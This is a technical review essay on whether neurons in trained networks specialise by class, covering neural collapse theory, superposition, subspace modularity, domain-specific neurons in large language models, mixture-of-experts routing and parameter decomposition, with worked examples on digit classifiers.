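A theorem about the best solution doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, followed training from start to finish in a network with one hidden layer. They assumed very small initial weights, steps so small that training is continuous, and images that are "orthogonally separable". Images are orthogonally separable if the cosine of the angle between any two of them is positive when they belong to the same class and negative when they don't.

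At first the weights are so small that the network gives every class nearly the same probability, whatever the image. While this holds, each neuron learns almost independently of the others. Its incoming weights turn toward the average image of one class, and its outgoing weights turn toward that class and away from the rest. Because images of other classes correlate negatively with the neuron's incoming weights, it soon fires only for its own class. Some neurons may instead stop firing altogether.

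From then on, each group's weights depend only on images of its own class. Training enlarges the weights without limit, but their direction settles. In the limit, all neurons in a group share one incoming and one outgoing weight direction and differ only in strength, so the whole group computes the same function as a single neuron. The group summary is then exact after rescaling. One can also view the shared incoming direction as a template for the digit, which explains why the group fires.

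This argument needs no weight penalty. Hong and Ling consider regularisation crucial, citing experiments in which networks without it did not collapse, but Min and colleagues cite networks that did collapse without explicit regularisation. Their theorem suggests that, at least for simple data, small initial weights and long training can have the same effect as a penalty.

However, ordinary digits don't satisfy the assumptions. Pixel brightness is never negative, so two raw images can't have a negative correlation. Subtracting the average image makes negative correlations possible, but a 4 and a 9 often have ink in the same places, so they may still correlate positively.

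For more than two classes, the theorem also requires

$$r^2 < (2K - 3)\,\mu_d\,\mu_s^2$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $r$ is the length of the longest image vector divided by that of the shortest. Every correlation within a class is at least $\mu_s$, and every correlation between classes is at most $-\mu_d$. With ten classes, $2K - 3$ is 17. Ten directions can't all have pairwise correlations below −1/9, so $\mu_d$ is at most 1/9, and $\mu_s$ must then be above 0.73 even if all images have the same length. Any two 4s, however differently people wrote them, would need a correlation that high. The theorem further requires each neuron to start with outgoing weights within about 19 degrees of the final pattern for one digit, which random weights almost never do.

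Min and colleagues believe that the condition on the data isn't needed in practice, and their MNIST experiment partly supports this. They trained 50 hidden neurons on the digits 0, 1 and 2, with small random initial weights and the average image subtracted. Although these images satisfied the correlation assumption only approximately, the trained neurons still formed three groups, with outgoing weights close to the predicted directions and average incoming weights that resembled the digits.

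Reducing the original images to their three main directions of variation left a relative error of about 61%. For the hidden layer's activity, the error was about 0.2%, so three directions captured almost all the activity of its 50 neurons. This is good evidence that assemblies can form without BEAN, but these three digits are easy to tell apart, so the experiment would be more informative with 4, 7 and 9.

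Min and colleagues also measured collapse in larger convolutional networks trained on all ten digits and on CIFAR-10. Collapse within classes was considerably stronger when they rescaled each image's activity to a standard size before it entered the final two-layer classifier.

### Codes that save energy

A separate argument for specialisation comes from neuroscience. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington and colleagues (2022) studied neurons whose activity can't be negative and for which either activity or weights must stay small. They proved that when several factors vary independently and are encoded linearly, the most efficient code uses separate neurons for each factor.

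Dorrell and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found that separate neurons are best if every combination of extreme values occurs at least sometimes, even if some combinations are much more common than others. The range of combinations that occur is therefore what matters, and full statistical independence isn't necessary.

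The reason is the constant each neuron needs to keep its activity from going below zero. Take two properties of a drawing, such as slant and thickness, each with values between −1 and 1. One code gives each property its own neuron, with activity equal to the property plus a constant. Another code rotates the two properties by 45 degrees, so that one neuron follows their sum and the other their difference. Both codes need equally large weights to recover the properties. The average energy, measured as squared activity, depends on which combinations occur:

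| Combinations of the two properties | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), equally often | 4 | 6 |
| The same four, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) at 40% each | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), equally often | 3 | 2 |

In the second row, the properties are strongly correlated, yet separate neurons are still more efficient. In the third row, the properties are uncorrelated, but they never reach extreme values together. Their sum and difference therefore stay within a narrower range, so the mixed neurons need smaller constants.

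By the same calculation, separate neurons for digit labels use less energy. If one neuron fires at 1 only for a 4 and another fires at 1 only for a 9, and the ten digits are equally common, their combined energy averages 0.2. Rotating this code by 45 degrees and adding the constant needed to keep activations non-negative raises the average to 0.7.

But this argument supports class specialists only in layers that need to represent the class itself, as the last hidden layer does. Earlier layers also represent strokes, positions and slants. An efficient code might give a vertical stroke its own neuron, which would then respond to both 4s and 9s, so the argument for specialised neurons is often a reason not to expect them to specialise by class.

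### Reasons for neurons to serve several classes

Superposition is the best-known argument against specialisation. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features and recover it. Neurons represented one feature each when features were often active, but became polysemantic as features became rarer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the conditions for superposition: there are more useful features than dimensions, few features are active at once, and the network can tolerate small errors from overlap.

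Digit classes are as sparse as possible, since only one is present at a time. Even two non-negative neurons could represent all ten digits, using directions spaced ten degrees apart between (1, 0) and (0, 1), but neighbouring digits would then differ very little. If each digit's outgoing weights point in that digit's direction, giving the correct digit a lead of 5 over its neighbour requires the length of the activity times the length of the weights to be about 330, compared with 5 for ten orthogonal directions. A penalty on weights or activity therefore favours separate neurons as long as there are enough of them.

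Digit classifiers might still lack room for features other than the classes, such as strokes and their positions. Whether these features overlap depends partly on how useful each one is. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found that many features get either a full dimension or no representation, depending on their importance to the loss. A network with limited room may therefore leave some features out instead of representing them in superposition.

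Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Random initial weights may make the same neuron the best match for two features, and training then strengthens both connections. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, two given features share their best neuron with probability $1/m$, so the expected number of collisions is $n(n-1)/(2m)$. In the simplest version of the model, about half of them survive training. With 256 features, that leaves about 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, but only about 4 out of 4,096.

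For ten digit classes and 500 neurons, the formula predicts only about 0.05 polysemantic neurons. The model also allows negative activity, and two features keep sharing a neuron only when one makes it positive and the other makes it negative. A ReLU neuron can't represent two classes that way. Chance is therefore a weak reason to expect neurons that mix digits in the last hidden layer, though it could matter more in earlier layers, which have many features.

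Knowing that a neuron fires for both 4s and 9s is not enough to tell which process produced that response. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point and reserves the stronger claim, that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, for cases where one can recover that many features from the layer's activity.

Another possibility is that both digits use the same stroke. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis et al., 2025) offers a theory of how structured mixed selectivity emerges in ReLU networks. In neuroscience, a neuron with mixed selectivity responds to a mixture of properties.

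Shared detectors could have an advantage early in training, as a small calculation illustrates. Suppose one neuron responds to a stroke found in every 4 and 9 but no other digit, and another responds equally strongly to a feature found only in 4s. At the start, the classifier assigns each digit a probability of about 10%. Averaged over all images, the updates to the shared neuron's outgoing weights are +0.08 toward 4 and 9 and −0.02 toward each other digit, while the exclusive neuron's are +0.09 toward 4 and −0.01 toward each other digit.

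These update vectors have lengths of about 0.126 for the shared neuron and 0.095 for the exclusive one. When weights start small, incoming and outgoing weights amplify each other, so both neurons grow exponentially, the shared one at a rate a third higher. By the time the exclusive neuron's weights have grown a hundredfold, the shared neuron's have grown about 460-fold. Exclusive detectors are still necessary to distinguish a 4 from a 9, but the network may end up with a group for both digits and smaller groups that separate them.

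Min and colleagues' assumption about the images rules out this situation, because if images of different digits always correlate negatively, no stroke detector can serve two digits well. The two theories can therefore both be correct, but for different data.

### Which conditions digit classifiers meet

The arguments for and against class specialists depend on conditions that one can check:

| Condition that favours class specialists | Ordinary digit classifiers |
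|---|---|
| Activations cannot be negative | Met by ReLU networks |
| The layer has at least as many neurons as classes | Easily met, with 64 to 500 neurons for ten digits |
| Penalties or very small initial weights favour simple solutions | Depends on the training settings |
| Training continues until the weights settle into a stable pattern | Often not met in short training runs |
| Earlier layers can give all images of a digit similar activity | Hard with one hidden layer, easier with more |
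| Different digits share few visual features | Roughly met by 0, 1 and 2, but not by 4 and 9 |

Theory therefore supports looking for class specialists in the last hidden layer of a deep digit classifier after long training with weight decay. It gives much less reason to expect them in earlier layers, where neurons represent parts that several digits share. Ranadive and colleagues likewise found that selective neurons mattered most near the output.

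Neural collapse theory predicts that grouping a fully collapsed network's neurons by activity or by outgoing weights would give the same ten groups. The MNIST networks of Lange and colleagues showed neither this agreement nor ten groups, so they were probably far from collapse. Training the same architecture for much longer and from much smaller initial weights would test whether the two groupings converge.

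## Evidence from larger models, and from directions instead of neurons

Larger models are a harder test of whether neuron groups can be read as specialists, because they represent far more than ten things and often have no fixed list of classes. Researchers have found neurons in language models that matter mainly for one kind of task. They have also found functions that share the same neurons and can be separated only by directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons' activity in a layer.

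### Separate neurons, separate directions and separate subspaces

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that a network can keep two functions apart without giving them different neurons. They multiply a layer's activity $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = (z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}})$$

Block $z_A$ should contain what function A needs, $z_B$ what function B needs, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ everything else. The kind of matrix allowed defines the kind of modularity:

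- Unit-level modularity allows $Q$ only to reorder the neurons, so A and B must use separate neurons.
- Orthogonal modularity allows $Q$ to rotate the space. A and B must use directions at right angles to each other, but each direction can run through many neurons.
- Linear modularity allows any invertible matrix, as long as it doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others. The directions for A and B no longer have to be at right angles.

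The definitions are nested, so a layer that meets a stricter one also meets the looser ones.

Two neurons are enough to see the effect of a rotation. Suppose their activations can be negative and depend on whether a digit is a 4 or a 9 and whether the pen was thick or thin:

| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Thick 4 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Thin 4 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Thick 9 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Thin 9 | −1.41 | 0 |

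Removing neuron A erases both the digit and the thickness for thick 4s and thin 9s, and changes nothing for thin 4s and thick 9s. Removing neuron B has the same effect with the two groups swapped, so neither neuron specialises in the digit or in the thickness. But A minus B depends only on the digit (1.41 for 4s, −1.41 for 9s), and A plus B depends only on the thickness (1.41 for thick digits, −1.41 for thin ones). Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns these two combinations into axes, and removing the A minus B axis erases the digit but leaves the thickness intact.

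A rotation can't always give each class its own axis, even when another linear map can. If neuron A has weights of 2 and 1 to the logits for 4 and 9, and neuron B has the reverse, the logits are $2a + b$ and $a + 2b$ (ignoring biases), where $a$ and $b$ are the neurons' activations. The directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) are 37 degrees apart, and a rotation would keep them at that angle, while axes are perpendicular.

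### What happened when researchers removed subspaces

Saha and colleagues tested these definitions by ablation in recurrent networks of 256 neurons. In one task, the network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which to report. Its accuracy was 87.2% on both. Removing the motion subspace, identified with a linear map, lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion, about chance, but only to 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour subspace lowered accuracy to 55.8% on colour but only to 84.6% on motion.

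They summarise such results by subtracting the larger unintended drop from the smaller intended one, which here gives 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or an index of about 0.28. Separate neurons and rotations both scored close to zero on this task. Random linear maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. These two controls are a good null comparison because they show that a map's flexibility alone can't produce the separation.

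In the same networks, Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point. Recordings alone therefore aren't enough to show which directions a network relies on.

Whether separate neurons are enough depends partly on the activation function. In networks trained on 11 tasks, Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that need different computations, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. Networks with softplus neurons, whose activity is always positive, scored 0.59 with separate neurons, 0.73 with a rotation and 0.70 with a linear map. Networks with tanh neurons, whose activity can have either sign, scored 0.00, 0.37 and 0.47. This agrees with the theories in which non-negative activity favours separate neurons. For pairs of tasks that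 share a computation, no linear map scored much above 0.05 in either type of network.

Saha and colleagues' abstract also describes the vision and language model results as coming from ablation, but they tested those models by retrieval. For vision, they looked for one subspace for an image's content and another for its style, using photographs redrawn in the styles of many paintings. They then counted how many of each test image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace had the same style or content. For language, they looked for subspaces for syntax and meaning, and tested whether each retrieved paraphrases or sentences with the same grammar.

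The table gives results for Swin-Base, an image transformer, and Pythia 410M, a language model. The vision columns show the ratio of matching neighbours found with the intended subspace to those found with the other one, so 1 means no separation. The language columns show the intended subspace's relative advantage for the top match, where 0 means no advantage and 1 means no matches were found with the other subspace.

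| Kind of map | Style | Content | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Bounded linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Separate neurons did badly in both models, and in the larger GPT-2 XL they gave no advantage. Part of this failure could be due to the search for the best reordering, which is only approximate. In ResNets, unlike the other vision models, even linear maps barely separated style from content.

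These results show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the models use them separately. Saha and colleagues suggest testing whether removing the content subspace harms object recognition but not texture judgments.

One control used MNIST digits drawn in 100 styles. Content and style separated again, but the exact image and the digit's class did not, because the exact image determines the digit. Whether a class has its own subspace therefore depends on which other function one tries to separate it from.

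### Neurons for kinds of reasoning

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did find specialised neurons. They tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these domains because each relies on a different network in the human brain. Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical inputs with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".

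They scored the neurons in each model's feed-forward layers, which process one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The score multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation by the effect of that activation on the answer:

$$\text{score}_i = (h_i^{\text{original}} - h_i^{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial (\text{logit difference})}{\partial h_i}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 after "The keys on the table" and 0.5 after "The key on the table", and each extra unit of activation raises the logit for "are" by 0.2 relative to "is". The neuron's score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3. This score is an approximation in a language model, because later layers are not linear. In the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, the corresponding score for an image of a 4 and an image of a 9 would be $(h_i^{(4)} - h_i^{(9)})(w_{i4} - w_{i9})$, which is exact. Unlike the selectivity index,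 this score would combine activity with outgoing weights.

For each task, Han and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons. They then measured the overlap between each pair of sets as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two tasks in the same domain therefore shared roughly 23% of their neurons, and two tasks from different domains about 6%. Random sets would share only 0.1%, so the domains are far from completely separate.

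They then took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another task, replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative input, which supports the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where 0.1% is about 1,770 neurons, this lowered accuracy by 24.0 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.1 points on tasks in different domains. Another table gives the same-domain drop as 18.3 points. That figure weights the four domains equally, while the 24.0-point figure appears to average over pairs of tasks, most of which involve formal reasoning, where the drops were largest.

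Han and colleagues repeated the test on this model with mean ablation and zero ablation. Each cell gives the drop on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the drop on tasks in other domains, in percentage points:

| Domain of the neurons | Alternative value | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
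| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods hurt performance more in the neurons' own domain than in others, so this pattern doesn't depend on the kind of ablation, but the size of the drop does. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages or with zero lowered performance by at most 8.5 points, so the model could usually answer without them. The larger drops came from supplying evidence for the wrong answer. The neurons can therefore steer answers in their own domain, but those answers depend on them much less than the headline figures suggest.

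The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Across all six models, its neurons did about four times as much damage within the domain as outside it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap matched the four domains much better than grouping them by the similarity of their text, which suggests that shared words and formats don't fully explain why tasks in one domain use the same neurons. Han and colleagues also tested the small model GPT-2, which fails the reasoning tasks, and found a clear separation only between language and everything else. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on being able to solve the tasks, although GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training.

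### A domain is not an output class

Unlike a class in a digit classifier, a domain such as physical reasoning has no logit of its own. "Floats" and "sinks" are each correct for different physical reasoning questions, so the neurons for that domain have to help the model choose between them. The closest equivalent in a digit classifier would be neurons that help distinguish digits in general, which is almost the opposite of a group that specializes in the digit 4.

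Domain neurons also need not form an assembly. One neuron might fire only for plural subjects and make "are" more likely, while another fires only for singular subjects and makes "is" more likely. Both would get positive scores on the agreement task and count as language neurons, even though they have opposite effects on the two answers and never fire on the same sentence. Han and colleagues did not test whether the neurons in a domain have similar outgoing weights, so their results are not evidence for or against weak parameter sharing.

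### Experts that handle unrelated topics

Some language models have groups of neurons built into their architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, a feed-forward layer consists of many separate networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The open model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and uses four for each token. Unlike the isolated digit experts, which were assigned their digits, these experts receive the tokens that the router learns to send them.

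Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (*RouterInterp*, 2026) asked whether each expert specialises in one coherent topic, such as medicine, or in several unrelated ones. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the model's activity, then chose the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. A language model described each feature, and they grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

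If an expert handled a single topic, its 20 features would fall into one cluster. On average they fell into 11.3 clusters in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller model. Random assignment to 50 equally large clusters would give 16.6. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than chance would produce, but they still cover many topics. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to herbs and spices.

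The random figure is probably too high, because unequal clusters would give a lower number. Shuffling the selected features among the experts would be a better null comparison. Requiring exactly one cluster is also strict, since descriptions of anatomy and of diseases could fall into different clusters even though both belong to medicine.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts mix topics. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, much as rare features can share neurons in superposition. Training also usually penalizes using experts unevenly, so if a batch of text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts.

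Earlier studies found experts that seemed to specialise in a language, in code or in refusing unsafe requests. Lasy and colleagues point out that these studies show only that an expert takes part in such a task. An expert that often processes Spanish may still process mostly other text.

Their method, RouterInterp, combines an expert's features into one written description, which another language model uses to predict when the router selects the expert. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, respectively, and always predicting "selected" would score about 0.26. The descriptions contain real information about the experts but leave much of the routing unexplained.

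### Splitting the weights instead of grouping neurons

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simple pieces, instead of treating neurons or experts as the parts. It looks for pieces that the network needs only on some inputs. The first version required too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for practical use. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the approach more scalable and recovered known mechanisms in toy models.

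Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a small language model. They split each weight matrix into pieces of the form

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Piece $c$ computes one number, $v_c \cdot h$, from the layer's activity and adds $u_c$ times that number to the output. An assembly is close to a special case. If $v_c$ is 1 for the neurons in a group and 0 for all others, and $u_c$ is the group's average outgoing weights, the piece is the summary that replaces each neuron's outgoing weights with the group's average. But $v_c$ can also combine neurons with different signs. In the example with thick and thin digits, $v_c$ = (0.71, −0.71) picks out the digit, although neither neuron does so alone.

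There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix, so training has to favour useful pieces. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be necessary on any input. A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is, as a number $g$ from 0 to 1. The method multiplies the piece by a value between $g$ and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. It chooses some of these values at random and others adversarially, to change the output as much as possible.

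This is stricter than removing all the unnecessary pieces at once. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one moves it by 3. The method therefore has to count both as necessary.

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition ended with about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Bushnaq and colleagues report that most pieces respond to recognisable kinds of text, and that those in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, usually span several attention heads. Some pieces still seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of $v_c \cdot h$.

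Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model's weights by hand, which changed how it predicts emotions. In a small hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, training worked better when it changed just the one piece whose description mentioned only German.

The pieces do not yet reproduce the model closely. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71, and using every piece at full strength gave 2.72. Keeping only the pieces judged necessary raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model reached after about 8% to 12% of its training. The output also changed drastically when the adversarial search ran for 160 steps or more, so some pieces judged unnecessary can still matter in combination.

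In their post about the work, as narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" to apply at scale. The published test supports only the claim that it partly works on a small model. The decomposition also left out the matrix that turns the final activity into logits. That matrix corresponds to the outgoing weights of a digit classifier's last hidden layer, so the decomposition doesn't test whether class assemblies exist there.

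### Why some studies find specialised neurons and others do not

Han and colleagues found neurons specific to a domain, whereas Saha and colleagues found almost no separation by neuron in vision and language models. Much of this conflict comes from differences in how many specialised neurons a study looks for. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, of which ten serve only syntax, ten serve only meaning and the rest serve both. A study of the top 0.1% for each function would find perfect specialists, but a study that divided most of the layer between the two functions would find almost none.

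Han and colleagues' results depend on the threshold used to select neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, disturbing the top 0.05% of neurons did about 13 times as much damage within a domain as outside it. For the top 5%, the ratio was only 2.6.

The tasks differ too. Saha and colleagues tried to separate syntax from meaning, though every sentence involves both. Han and colleagues put grammar and word meaning in the same domain, so they would expect the two to share neurons. Their specialists separate language from arithmetic or physics, a much larger difference than the one between syntax and meaning.

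The two research groups also measured different parts of the network. Han and colleagues studied neurons inside the feed-forward layers, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors keeping some functions in individual neurons. Saha and colleagues used the averaged output of a late layer. In a transformer, this output is a running sum to which all earlier layers add. Almost nothing in the architecture distinguishes its individual coordinates, so they are less likely to hold separate functions.

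The range of inputs explains much of the remaining difference from the results of Lasy and colleagues, who used a broad collection of text and found many topics in each expert. A neuron that looks specific to physics among 46 tasks could also respond to recipes, which none of those tasks include. Similarly, a test on ten digits can only show specialization relative to those digits.

An assembly is a group of neurons, so failing to find assemblies doesn't show that a network fails to separate its classes internally. The separation could lie in directions that run through many neurons. But finding separate subspaces isn't evidence for assemblies either, because linear separation is almost automatic near the output. If the ten digits' outgoing weight vectors are linearly independent, some linear map gives every logit its own axis, even when every neuron supports several digits. One can then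 remove the evidence for the 4 without changing any other logit.

The neurons with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) toward the 4 and the 9 illustrate this. If both have activation 1, both logits are 3. Removing the direction for 4 changes the activations to −1 and 2, which lowers the logit for 4 to 0 and leaves the logit for 9 at 3. This separates the two digits perfectly, although neither neuron specialises in a digit and a ReLU neuron could never output −1.

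A digit classifier would allow a direct comparison of neurons and directions. Researchers could remove a group of 50 neurons assigned to the digit 4, then separately remove the best 50-dimensional subspace found by rotation, and measure the damage from each on new images. If removing the neurons lowers accuracy on 4s as much as removing the subspace does, and harms accuracy on other digits no more, then neurons are a good unit for describing how the layer handles the 4. If removing the subspace does much better on these measures, the group includes neurons used for other digits or leaves out neurons used to recognize 4s.
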